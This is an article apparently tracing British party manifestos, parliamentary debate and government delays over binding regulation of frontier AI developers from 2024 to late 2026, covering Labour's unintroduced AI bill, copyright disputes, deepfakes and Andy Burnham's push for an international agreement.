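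The committee told the next government to be ready to legislate if regulators' existing powers proved inadequate, but it still did not demand an immediate law. It considered the £10 million for regulators clearly insufficient. Parliament dissolved two days later, so the Conservative government never replied.

Ministers had continued to seek voluntary promises. Sixteen AI companies agreed at the follow-up summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May to publish safety frameworks defining the risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. These commitments went further than those made at Bletchley, but each company would set its own limits, and no regulator could punish a company for ignoring them.

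### What Labour said it would do differently

Labour's first proposal was stricter than its later ones. In June 2023 Lucy Powell, then its digital policy spokesperson, told *The Guardian* that developers should need a licence to build large AI models, as companies do in medicine and nuclear power. Licensing would let the state block a model before it is built, as well as punish its developer afterwards.

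Peter Kyle, who became shadow technology secretary that September, proposed a narrower change. On 4 February 2024, two days before the government published its consultation response, he told the BBC that Labour would replace the voluntary agreement on testing with a statutory code. Companies would have to share their test data with the government and explain what they were testing for. They would also have to carry out safety tests under independent oversight and tell the government when they planned to develop a system above a certain level of capability.

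Kyle's plan would have given AISI a legal right to information it then received only by agreement. Requiring disclosure is less drastic than requiring a licence, though, because a government can learn that a model is dangerous and still have no power to stop its release.

By the spring of 2024 the two main parties agreed on much of AI policy. Neither proposed a single regulator for every use of AI, and both supported AISI and thought the few companies building the most capable models would eventually need legal duties. They disagreed about when to impose these duties. The Conservatives first wanted a workable design for a law and evidence that voluntary measures were failing, while Labour was ready to make testing duties compulsory without waiting for that evidence. Sunak called the election for 4 July, so his ministers left office without publishing the update on developers' responsibilities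 they had promised by the end of the year.

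## AI in party manifestos and election campaigns

Seven parties in Great Britain published manifestos between 10 and 19 June 2024, and five of them made promises about AI. *If you care about AI, this is who you should vote for* (Tucker, 2024) found that AI had been almost absent from party literature at the 2019 general election. In 2024 only Labour promised binding rules specifically for the companies building the most powerful models. None of the parties' AI pledges mentioned people losing control of AI or criminals using it to build weapons, the dangers Sunak had described less than eight months earlier.

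### What the parties promised

The dates and word counts in the table come from *Wmatrix corpus analysis of UK General Election Manifestos* (2024) by UCREL, a language research centre at Lancaster University.

| Party | Launch and length | Frontier or extreme risk | Binding rules for AI developers | Other aims for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 13 June, 23,800 words | Singles out the most powerful models, names no danger | Yes, for a "handful" of companies | More data centres, a National Data Library, spotting cancer |
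| Conservative | 11 June, 25,300 words | Claims British leadership on AI safety, names no danger | No | £1.5 billion for computing, faster use in the NHS, protection for creative industries |
| Liberal Democrat | 10 June, 21,400 words | Wants common international standards for assessing risk | A framework for all sectors, with its legal force unstated | Openness about AI in the public sector, a say for citizens |
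| Green | 12 June, 19,000 words | Refers to "future risks of AI" | "Precautionary" regulation in line with Europe | Protection for artists and workers, fair access to benefits |
| Reform UK | 17 June, 6,700 words | No | No | None |
| SNP | 19 June, 7,800 words | No | No | Research, investment, ethical use in public services |
| Plaid Cymru | 13 June, 16,600 words | No | No | None |

The Conservative Party's *Clear Plan. Bold Action. Secure Future* (2024) compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The party promised to continue investing in clusters of powerful computers, partly for research into safe and responsible AI. It took credit for leading international work on AI safety but proposed no law governing AI developers, although its ministers had written in February that every country would eventually need one. It did highlight the recent Act on self-driving vehicles and expected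 these vehicles to be on British roads within five years.

Computer Weekly's *General election 2024* (2024) reported that the Liberal Democrats wanted a "clear, workable and well-resourced" framework for AI across all sectors. This was broader than Labour's pledge because it would have covered a bank or a recruiter using AI as well as the developer. But it was less definite about enforcement. The party called for a "legally binding" framework for biometric surveillance, such as facial recognition, but did not use those words about AI in general. It also wanted Britain to join the Trade and Technology Council, where the United States and the European Union discussed technology policy, and to agree common standards with other countries for testing and auditing AI. Such standards could have applied to frontier developers if governments had written them into law.

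The Green Party promised to push for a precautionary approach, which normally means acting on a plausible danger before it is proven. The Conservatives had taken nearly the opposite position in February, when they said they would legislate only once the risks were better understood. The Greens also wanted to align British policy with "our neighbours in Europe". The EU had just approved its AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Copying those rules would have placed binding duties on frontier developers, in more detail than Labour proposed. But the Greens did not say they would copy them, and their sentence about Europe also mentioned UNESCO, whose recommendations on AI ethics have no legal force.

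Tucker recommended the Greens to voters concerned about AI's effect on the environment, but noted that no party had proposed concrete measures on it. The Green manifesto's text on AI mentioned the environment only in the phrase "environmentally responsible benefits". The party's firmest AI commitments were to protect the intellectual property of artists, writers and musicians, and to respect workers' interests when AI changes their working conditions. Elsewhere in the manifesto, the party opposed police use of facial recognition.

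The SNP (2024) included one sentence on AI in a list of demands its MPs would make of the British government. They would ask for research and investment, and for public services to use AI in an "open, ethical and transparent" way. Tucker counted this as a call for regulation, which is a generous reading because the sentence doesn't mention any rules.

Tucker found no AI pledge from Plaid Cymru or Reform UK. Reform UK's *Our Contract with You* was the shortest of the seven documents, so it left out many subjects, including AI. It promised to scrap thousands of laws that it said were holding companies back. That promise would be in tension with new duties for AI developers, although a party can oppose employment law and still want rules for a dangerous technology.

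The Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), which stands only in Northern Ireland, wanted stronger regulation to stop AI from undermining democracy. It also opposed letting AI developers collect books and works of art without permission. Tucker called the DUP the only party to discuss AI's dangers to democracy in general. The Greens came close, promising to amend the Online Safety Act to protect political debate from "falsehoods, fakes and half-truths".

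Parties also disagreed about data, which is needed by developers to train AI models and by public bodies to use them. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Election Manifesto Overview* (2024), the Conservatives planned to digitise NHS processes through a shared data platform. Labour proposed a National Data Library for research and public services, and a single identifier to help services share information about children and families. The Liberal Democrats put more emphasis on limiting data sharing. They wanted to stop public bodies passing personal data to the Home Office for immigration enforcement, and to introduce a charter protecting patients' right to opt out of sharing their data.

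The public's strongest demand was for the government or regulators to have the power to stop the use of a seriously harmful AI product, but no party spelled out such a power in its manifesto. Labour's rules, or a Liberal Democrat or Green framework, might still have included one.

### Labour's sentence

In its 2024 manifesto, *Change*, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" to make AI models safe to build and use. It also promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. Labour made both promises in one sentence on page 35, in the chapter on economic growth.

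The surrounding text is mostly about helping industry, so the rules for AI developers read as one part of a plan for growth. On the same page, Labour promised to remove planning barriers to data centres and to set up a Regulatory Innovation Office, which would help regulators update their rules and approve new products faster.

The firmest word in Labour's pledge is "binding", which commits the party to rules that companies can be punished for breaking. Further voluntary promises like those made at Bletchley and Seoul would not fulfil the pledge, nor would extra money for AISI if developers could still refuse its tests. The pledge also puts the duties on the companies that build the models. A law requiring hospitals to check AI tools before using them might protect patients well, but it would regulate AI at the point of use, and Labour was offering to go beyond that.

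*UK Labour Party's Manifesto Introduces Regulation of AI* (2024), a note published by the law firm Akin on the day of the launch, pointed out that Labour did not say which handful of companies it meant. Labour could have meant the seven that had published safety policies before the Bletchley summit, or the sixteen that had signed the Seoul commitments three weeks before the manifesto appeared.

"Most powerful" is difficult to turn into law for another reason. If the law covered the five most capable models in the world, a model able to help someone build a biological weapon would escape the rules as soon as five better ones came out, even though it was no safer than before. A fixed threshold, such as an amount of computing power used in training, would keep that model covered, but more companies would cross it each year as computing became cheaper, until the law applied to far more than a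 handful. Ministers could adjust the threshold over time, as the Conservatives had suggested in February, but someone would then have to decide which older models no longer needed to be covered.

The pledge does not list any duties either. Labour had been more specific before the campaign, when Peter Kyle proposed his statutory code on testing. Osborne Clarke's *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?*, another law firm's analysis, reported that Labour still intended to put companies' voluntary commitments on a legal footing and require frontier developers to release their safety data. Labour left both plans out of the manifesto. A spokesperson's plans do not carry the authority of a manifesto, and a new minister can drop them more easily.

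Very different laws would therefore fulfil the promise. Parliament could pass a mild law that required each developer to publish a safety policy and fined any that broke its own, though a company could comply by writing an undemanding policy. A much stricter law could ban companies from training a large model without a licence, as Lucy Powell proposed in 2023, so that the government could stop a model before it was trained.

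Labour's manifesto set no deadline for regulating AI developers, and it named neither a penalty for them nor a regulator to impose one. It was more specific on other subjects. It promised to introduce legislation on workers' rights within 100 days, and it said water companies that polluted rivers would face automatic fines, blocked bonuses and criminal charges for persistent offenders.

Because the promise lacked detail, ministers could consult before choosing the duties, and the convention that the Lords do not vote down manifesto bills would protect almost any version they chose. The lack of detail also made the promise easy to postpone. Unlike the workers' rights bill, which was due within 100 days, the AI rules had no deadline, so ministers could say at any point before the next election that they were still coming. No dedicated AI bill had appeared by early December 2026.

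Slaughter and May's *What do the Pope, the Republic of Korea and the Labour manifesto* observed that the Conservative government had already suggested binding rules for the frontier AI developers that Labour promised to regulate. Labour committed to act on these developers, whereas the Conservatives had set conditions for doing so. In April 2024, Conservative ministers had also announced an offence of creating sexually explicit deepfakes, but the bill that was to contain it fell when Sunak called the election.

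### AI as a campaign issue

The leaders' debates of June 2024 were mainly about tax, the NHS, immigration and the cost of living. AI policy suited that format poorly because the two main parties agreed on most of it, and a dispute over whether to impose binding rules on a few developers now or later would have taken time to explain. Voters also put little pressure on the parties, since the rise in concern recorded by the ONS came only after the election.

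LBC's *Labour commits to introducing AI regulation for tech giants* (2024), a news agency report published on the afternoon of the launch, described Labour's pledge as rules for the "biggest" AI firms. This slightly changed the meaning, because Labour had promised to regulate the developers of the most *powerful* models, and a company with a few hundred staff can build one. "Tech giants" suggests a policy about the wealth and market power of large companies, which is probably easier to sell to voters but would require different laws.

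Lawyers read the parties' AI pledges most closely because they had clients to advise. Mishcon de Reya, for example, explained how each party's plans might affect businesses that supply or use AI. It thought these effects mattered more to those businesses than the "deepfake election" that some commentators feared. Tucker wanted voters to compare the parties on AI but accepted that it was unlikely to be their priority.

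Tucker also thought the variety of pledges showed that an earlier "panic" about AI was subsiding. The manifestos are weak evidence for this because parties choose promises they hope will win votes. A politician who privately feared a catastrophe would still have had good reason to campaign on hospital waiting lists, so the parties' silence on extreme risk is better evidence of what they thought voters wanted to hear about.

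### Deepfakes and AI as a campaign tool

Worry about deepfakes in British politics predates the 2024 general election. In October 2023, on the first day of Labour's annual conference, a fake recording circulated in which Keir Starmer appeared to swear at staff. In another fake a month later, Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, appeared to dismiss the importance of Armistice Day commemorations on the weekend of a pro-Palestinian march. Khan told the BBC that the fake had almost caused serious disorder. During the election campaign, a doctored clip made Wes Streeting, a senior Labour politician, appear to insult his colleague Diane Abbott.

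In a September 2024 report, the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security identified 16 viral cases of AI-generated disinformation or deepfakes during the British general election, and 11 in that summer's European Parliament and French elections combined. It found no evidence that any of them had meaningfully changed a result, and concluded that most people who saw the material already held political views that matched it.

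Sixteen is a small number for a national campaign, but it includes only cases that went viral and that the researchers found. Fakes shared in private messages would be much harder to detect. A count of cases also cannot measure persuasion, because researchers would need to know who saw a fake, who believed it, and how they would otherwise have voted. The finding on results is most secure for the national outcome, since Labour won by 290 seats. An effect is harder to rule out in a constituency decided by a few dozen votes.

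The centre was more concerned about harms that do not show up in election results. Some voters were unsure whether genuine material was real, and some deepfakes provoked online abuse of the politicians they depicted. The researchers also criticised candidates who used AI in campaign material without labelling it.

Some campaign uses of AI were not deceptive. In Brighton Pavilion, the businessman Steve Endacott stood as "AI Steve", with an AI avatar that talked to voters and collected their policy ideas. He came last with 179 votes.

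Labour's pledge on powerful models had little to do with faked political recordings such as those of Starmer and Khan. Anyone can clone a politician's voice with a cheap tool far less advanced than frontier models, and rules for a handful of leading developers would leave most such tools untouched. The other half of the pledge dealt only with sexually explicit fakes, so it would not have covered the recordings either. Fake political news is the kind of AI harm people most often report worrying about, and the DUP and Green manifestos had more on it than Labour's.

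### The elections of May 2026

On 7 May 2026 voters elected the Scottish Parliament, the Senedd (the Welsh parliament) and many English councils. None of these bodies could have carried out Labour's pledge. The Scottish and Welsh devolution laws do not list AI, but they reserve to Westminster most of the subjects a frontier AI law would rely on, including product safety, data protection and telecommunications. Employment law is also reserved in both countries, which limits what a Scottish or Welsh party can promise workers who lose their jobs to AI.

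Scottish and Welsh ministers control health, education, economic development and planning. They can decide whether doctors use AI to read scans, what schools teach about it and how much help to give people who need to retrain. They can also refuse to buy a product if its developer will not share its safety tests. That gives them some influence over companies that sell to hospitals, but very little over a frontier developer with customers worldwide.

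Data centres make AI partly a local political issue. English councils decide most planning applications for them, although ministers in London can take over a decision, and the Scottish and Welsh governments run their own planning systems. In November 2025 the British government chose north and south Wales for AI growth zones, areas where it promises data centre developers faster planning decisions and grid connections. Candidates there could take positions on construction jobs, electricity and land and act on them if elected, though they could make no enforceable promises about how a company in California tests its models.

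In *On Scotland's Side* (2026), the SNP told voters that a vote for the party was a vote for a referendum on independence. John Swinney opened by naming four aims: a growing economy, an end to child poverty, better public services and a protected environment. AI was not one of them, though in 2024 the party had presented it as a way to support the economy and public services.

Two months after the elections, AI was still not among the top national concerns in Ipsos's monthly index.

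### The next general election

The parties have until August 2029 to write their next manifestos, and the Liberal Democrats started early. Their 2025 *Policy Paper 158*, on science, innovation and technology, devotes one part to a national AI strategy. Party members vote on such papers at conference, and the manifesto draws on the policies they approve. The strategy takes up about 15 pages, including two on regulation and two on copyright. Other sections cover skills, computing infrastructure, public debate and trust. The party is evidently preparing to say more about AI than it did in 2024, and to treat safety rules as one part of a broad programme.

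Labour will have to decide whether to repeat, revise or drop its manifesto pledge on AI regulation. The convention in the Lords protects promises from the manifesto on which the government won the most recent election, so a pledge still unfulfilled in 2029 would lose that protection unless Labour made it again. Repeating it word for word would invite voters to ask why Labour had not kept it the first time. A pledge that named the duties, the regulator and a date would be more convincing.

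## Labour under Keir Starmer: a promised bill that was not introduced

For most of Keir Starmer's two years as prime minister, his ministers said they would legislate on the most powerful AI models. They worked on a short bill, replaced it in June 2025 with a plan for a much longer one, and had published neither when Starmer left office in July 2026.

### One sentence in the King's Speech

Labour had governed for 12 days when the King opened Parliament on 17 July 2024. In *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), ministers promised to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. That sentence named no bill, although the one before it, on workers' rights, named the Employment Rights Bill. Ministers introduced the Employment Rights Bill in October 2024, and it became law in December 2025.

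The wording was already weaker than the manifesto's, which had promised binding regulation. The government now promised only to seek legislation, which it could do without introducing a bill.

Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024) reported that the King's Speech programme had more than 35 bills but no specific law on AI. Law firm Taylor Wessing's *UK AI, data and cybersecurity legislation announced in King's Speech* (2024) called it odd that ministers had mentioned AI legislation in the speech but left it out of the list of bills in the briefing notes. Law firm Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* found nothing in either document about what the requirements would be.

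According to GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer*, Starmer was about to introduce an AI bill in the speech but pulled it at the last minute, for reasons the government did not disclose. If that is right, the first delay came nearly four months before Donald Trump won the American election, so fear of Trump's government is unlikely to have caused it.

### What the short bill would have done

Peter Kyle, who in opposition had proposed a statutory code on testing, was now technology secretary. The PoliticsHome opinion piece *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* quotes his warning that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". The manifesto had not mentioned this danger.

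Kyle gave his fullest account of the bill to MPs on 3 December 2024, in the evidence session published as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024). The bill would turn the voluntary code on frontier AI into law without changing its content. It would also make AISI an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day, with its objectives set in law. Kyle wanted to protect the institute from political games by "any Minister of the day, including me". He told the committee that nobody could go on television and justify leaving such a powerful technology to a voluntary code among the companies. But he also stressed that he would not change the level of regulation companies had already accepted, because the industry "might be listening".

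The promises made at Bletchley and Seoul were hard to turn into law because they were separate and did not form a single code. The bill could have required companies to follow the safety frameworks they wrote themselves, or to open their models to outside testing.

City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* reported that, under the promised bill, companies would have had to submit large language models to AISI for testing. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* gave a similar account. In September 2026 *The Guardian* reported that ministers had worked on compulsory pre-release tests, but that the plan had lapsed.

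Compulsory testing would have mattered even for companies that were already cooperating, because a voluntary arrangement can end whenever the company or its own government wants it to. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the *Telegraph*, reported that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share unreleased models with AISI and had since dropped the request. A British law would have given the companies a legal duty to weigh against that request.

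None of these accounts of the bill mentions a power to block a model that failed its tests. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed access to models and a power to stop them as separate gaps in British rules.

In January 2025 ministers replied to the Commons committee report that the Conservatives had not answered before the election. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), they agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said they would "shortly" publish a consultation on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. They also repeated the promise to put AISI on a statutory footing. Starmer's government never published the consultation.

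### Waiting for Washington

Ministers had been expected to introduce the bill before Christmas 2024. By February 2025, three Labour sources said it would not appear before the summer. City AM reported that ministers were reassessing their approach because Trump favoured deregulation, and that they did not want to discourage investment by American technology firms. Computing wrote that fear of a backlash from Washington had repeatedly delayed the bill.

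TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill to Appease* also reported that the bill was delayed to appease the Trump camp, citing anonymous Labour sources who had spoken to *The Guardian*. The three articles therefore probably rely on the same few conversations and count as one piece of evidence.

Ministers' public actions that month are consistent with the sources' account but do not prove it. On 11 February, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, which followed the Bletchley and Seoul summits, about 60 countries including China signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but Britain and the United States refused. The American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked Europe's "excessive regulation" in his speech there. The British government said that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. Starmer's spokesman said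 he was not aware of the American reasons for refusing.

The British explanation is plausible. The declaration had no legal force, and people who wanted stronger safety rules had also criticised it as weak, so a government that took AI risk seriously could have refused to sign it in good faith. The refusal still looked awkward for the country that had brought the United States and China together at Bletchley 15 months earlier.

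Three days after the refusal, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Trump's allies disliked official work on both subjects, so dropping them removed a possible source of conflict. The change did not reduce the institute's testing powers, because it had none. It also does not show that ministers had given up on the bill, because weapons and cyberattacks were among the dangers for which they wanted compulsory testing.

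Ministers kept promising to legislate. On 10 February, as the Paris summit opened, a peer asked whether there was a plan. Patrick Vallance, the science minister, replied that the government remained committed to a bill and was refining its proposals. On 29 April another peer asked whether the bill would come in 2025, and Vallance gave almost the same answer, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary debates.

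### How copyright became tied to the bill

While the AI bill was delayed, Parliament was considering the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which dealt with matters such as digital identity, health records and a national map of underground pipes and cables. Peers used it to argue over how AI companies obtain their training data.

Training AI models involves copying huge quantities of text, images and music. British law lets researchers copy works for computer analysis without permission if the research is non-commercial, but it has no such exception for commercial products. In December 2024 ministers proposed one that would let developers copy any work they had lawful access to unless the copyright owner had opted out.

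Musicians, writers and film-makers objected that this would make them police the companies, and that they could not tell whether a developer had used their work. Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the Lords without a party, proposed an amendment to make AI companies disclose the copyrighted works they had used. Peers passed it by 272 votes to 125 on 12 May 2025. The government used its Commons majority to remove it, and peers sent back new versions. Ministers argued that the data bill was the wrong place to settle the question and that they should first finish considering the replies to their consultation.

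In early June, with the two Houses still deadlocked, Kyle decided to replace his planned narrow bill on large language models with a wider one covering both safety and copyright, according to Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*. The new bill would not be ready before the next King's Speech, which government sources thought might come in May 2026. Hockley (2025), in *UK delays AI bill at pivotal moment*, called the new bill "comprehensive" and noted that the Lords were about to vote again on disclosure.

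Peers gave way that week, and the data bill became law on 19 June. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI and copyright*, the final text lacked the protections creators had wanted but gave ministers a statutory timetable for dealing with the issue. Ministers had nine months to publish a report on copyright and AI and an assessment of the economic effects.

Ministers could offer creators the promise of a wider bill while voting down the amendment. But this meant that the safety duties that Kyle had described as little more than existing practice had to wait for a settlement between artists and AI companies, who wanted opposite things. Ministers would have faced a similar problem even with the short bill, because peers could have tried to amend it to include the disclosure clause they had just lost.

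The Data (Use and Access) Act also made it a crime to create a sexually explicit deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Labour thus kept its manifesto promise on deepfakes, but the Act's passage helped to delay the regulation of frontier developers that the same manifesto sentence had promised.

### Liz Kendall and the second King's Speech

Liz Kendall replaced Kyle as technology secretary in September 2025. Two months later, in the exchange recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025), a minister told the Lords that the government could not "confirm the timing of any such Bill". Ministers routinely refuse to discuss the next session's bills, so the answer alone proves little. But when Vallance was asked about timing in April, he had at least said the government remained committed to legislation.

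By March 2026 ministers were arguing that they did not need one of the bill's main parts, additional statutory powers for AISI. According to Hersey (2026), in *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern*, the AI minister thought AISI did not need them because the government could regulate quickly if something went wrong. Hersey thought ministers now cared more about AI sovereignty, Britain's ability to build and control AI for itself, than about preventing risks.

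The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 did not include an AI bill, despite what Jones called repeated commitments to one. The briefing notes from the Prime Minister's Office, *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), list 37 bills, including one on ticket touts and another to let ministers nationalise steel companies.

The bill most relevant to AI was the Regulating for Growth Bill, which would create "sandboxes". In a sandbox, the government temporarily relaxes a rule so that a company can test a new product under supervision, and can make the change permanent if the trial succeeds. Ministers gave AI products as one example. They said the bill was "not about deregulation" and promised safeguards for consumers and workers. But its purpose was to help companies whose products were held back by existing rules, whereas Labour's manifesto had promised new duties for companies that faced too few.

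### Ministers' case for the present system

In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, the Conservative peer Mark Harper asked why the government had changed its approach (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister, replied that AI is a general-purpose technology and that existing regulators understand the companies, customers and dangers in their own sectors. Ministers had written to 19 regulators in January asking each for a plan to make AI innovation safe. Some laws, including those on data protection and online safety, already covered AI across many sectors.

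Lloyd also defended AISI's voluntary testing, saying that the institute had tested more than 30 models and that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of what it found. This is good evidence that voluntary testing can make models safer, but weaker evidence of what would happen if a company refused a test or rejected the findings.

Labour had never promised a single law for every use of AI. The argument about sectors is a strong one against such a law, because a medicines regulator is better placed than a new AI regulator to judge software that reads scans. Kyle had also warned MPs against a law that tried to name every possible use. Harper had asked about a commitment to legislate across sectors, and Lloyd answered that question without addressing the handful of companies mentioned in the manifesto.

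Labour ministers had earlier treated the two ideas as parts of one policy. In March 2025 Vallance wrote that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, while the government was also promising a law for the most powerful models. In June 2026 Lloyd still said that "most" systems should be regulated at the point of use, but proposed no new duties for the rest.

In February 2026, a parliamentary committee asked Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, how Britain manages risks while companies are designing and developing AI. According to the transcript published by UK Parliament, he replied that the government can regulate better when people name particular harms, and that developers must already obey general laws such as those on privacy. Privacy law limits what a developer may do with personal data, but it does not require the developer to check whether a model can help someone produce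 a biological weapon, a particular harm that Sunak had named in 2023 and Kyle in 2025.

The claim that ministers could regulate quickly is more credible than it may seem. In April 2025 Parliament took a single day to pass an emergency law to keep the British Steel furnaces running. Ministers can also now change some rules without a new Act. In 2026 they took a power to amend the Online Safety Act to deal with AI chatbots that produce illegal content, as Nation.Cymru's *Westminster 'must get better at governing for a world with AI'* reported.

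But the steel law dealt with a known problem at one company. A frontier AI law would have to cover far more, and after two years of work ministers had not published a draft. Legislating quickly would also do little after some accidents, such as the public release of a dangerous model, because a law cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### Why the bill stopped

American pressure is the best-supported explanation for the delay in the winter of 2024–25, because Labour sources gave it at the time. It does not easily explain why the bill was left out of the King's Speech in July 2024, when Joe Biden was president. Kyle also promised MPs the bill in December, four weeks after Trump's election. None of the reports describes an American demand that Britain abandon the bill, though ministers may not have needed one if they expected Trump's government to retaliate over trade or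 investment.

The failure to introduce the bill is hard to separate from the government's search for economic growth. On 13 January 2025 Starmer launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan, written by Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped Sunak to organise the Bletchley summit. Clifford made 50 recommendations for building computing capacity, opening up public data and spreading AI through the economy and public services. Kidron told the Lords that ministers had accepted all of them in whole or in part. One called for looser copyright rules on training data, which AI companies favoured in their dispute over copyright. Just Security, an American website on law and policy, criticised Kyle for borrowing the industry's language when he complained that "blockers" had held back growth.

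Ministers wanted to protect investment in AI. Kyle told MPs that £24.3 billion of the £63 billion that companies had pledged at an investment summit in October 2024 was directly related to AI. In January 2025 ministers evidently still thought they could have both growth and the bill. In their response to Clifford's plan that month, as SCL noted, they repeated that they would put AISI on a statutory footing. They seem to have changed their minds when they began to worry about how American investors would react.

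Some of the economic arguments do not apply to the bill Labour promised. According to the notes to the 2026 King's Speech, nearly a third of the leaders of British AI start-ups were considering moving abroad because of complex regulation and a shortage of capital. A law for the few companies building the most powerful models would have applied to almost none of those start-ups.

There is much less evidence for industry lobbying as a separate cause. TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* reported that politicians calling for binding rules suspected it, but suspicion among the bill's supporters does not show what companies asked for or what ministers conceded. Kyle's reassurance to an industry that "might be listening" shows he cared how companies would respond. Frontier developers had an obvious interest in keeping their commitments voluntary, but without records of their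 meetings with ministers, it is impossible to tell whether they persuaded ministers not to introduce the bill or ministers lost their nerve unprompted.

The copyright dispute explains Kyle's switch in June 2025 and the year's delay that came with it, but not why there was still no bill in May 2026. If copyright was too difficult to settle, ministers could have separated the two subjects again and gone back to the short bill. By then they were saying that AISI did not need new powers, so they had also changed their view of safety law.

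Few voters named AI as a leading concern, so the government risked losing little support by delaying the bill. This helps to explain why nothing ended the delays, but it could not have started them, and no minister has said that the government let the bill slip because voters would not mind. The workers' rights bill also faced strong opposition from business, but trade unions that help to fund the party were watching its 100-day deadline. The AI bill had no deadline and no comparable group inside the party to insist on one.

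## Labour under Andy Burnham: international agreement first

Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and inherited Labour's unkept promise on the most powerful AI models. AI had played little part in his rise to office. By the end of November he was warning MPs that the world was near a "tipping point" and asking the largest economies to agree on safeguards. He still wanted that agreement to come before a dedicated British law.

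### The handover in July

Manthorpe wrote in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that AI was "not a priority" for Burnham before he took office. His team thought the government was already getting a lot right. They hoped to use AI to improve public services, spread its economic benefits beyond London and reduce Britain's dependence on the United States. None of the plans Manthorpe listed would have put duties on frontier developers, although Josh Simons, one of Burnham's AI advisers, had written a book calling for technology platforms to be regulated as "utilities for democracy".

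Burnham's voters were not pressing him on AI either. The day after he took office, Coleman (2026) doubted in *Andy Burnham needs a 'sovereign and safe AI' policy* that people in Burnham's constituency, Makerfield, were "losing sleep over access to Fable 5". The Trump administration had cut off access to Fable 5, an Anthropic model, in June. Coleman still wanted Labour to adopt an AI policy, so that Britain would have a say before other countries settled the technology's future.

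The Fable episode had alarmed people who work on AI policy outside the United States. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, warned that Britain could not be sure of access to the best models, or of the terms. It argued that Burnham should use British strengths as bargaining chips, including AISI, the only body outside the United States to which Anthropic had given early access to its Mythos models.

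Burnham's reorganisation of government had mixed effects on AI policy. He promoted Kanishka Narayan, who had held the lowest ministerial rank under Starmer, and gave him a place at cabinet. But he also abolished the science and technology department, so technology no longer had its own secretary of state as a full member of the cabinet. The business department, which took over the work, had many other responsibilities.

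### Pressure in September, and Narayan's answer

In September Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could threaten humanity's survival within ten years at more than 10%. The *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. When the Liberal Democrat leader asked about that report in the Commons, Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Even if the report was right, Anthropic had broken no law, because AISI can test only what developers agree to show it.

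Some parliamentarians wanted much stronger powers. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported that peers had called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support Labour MP Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

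Britain was due to take over the 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. On 22 September, Burnham said he would use it to seek a global agreement on AI, with Britain as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026) reports that he also insisted that governments, not technology companies, should take the biggest decisions about AI.

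At home, Narayan (2026) neither promised a law nor ruled one out. He wrote to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, on 23 September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He was blunter in public a week later, complaining of too much "doomerism" at Westminster and calling for a middle ground between that and "boomerism" (Politics Home's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026)).

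Narayan set out his case at greater length in a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate, which began with four inspectors. Narayan concluded that protecting people takes expert institutions as well as new laws, and he praised AISI and its technical specialists, who number about a hundred. He promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but did not name any law he thought necessary for frontier developers.

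This history supports his critics' case at least as well as his own. The inspectors of 1833 worked under a new Act that limited children's working hours and let inspectors enter the mills. AISI has the expertise that was missing under the early factory laws, but no Act gives it a right of entry or a standard to enforce.

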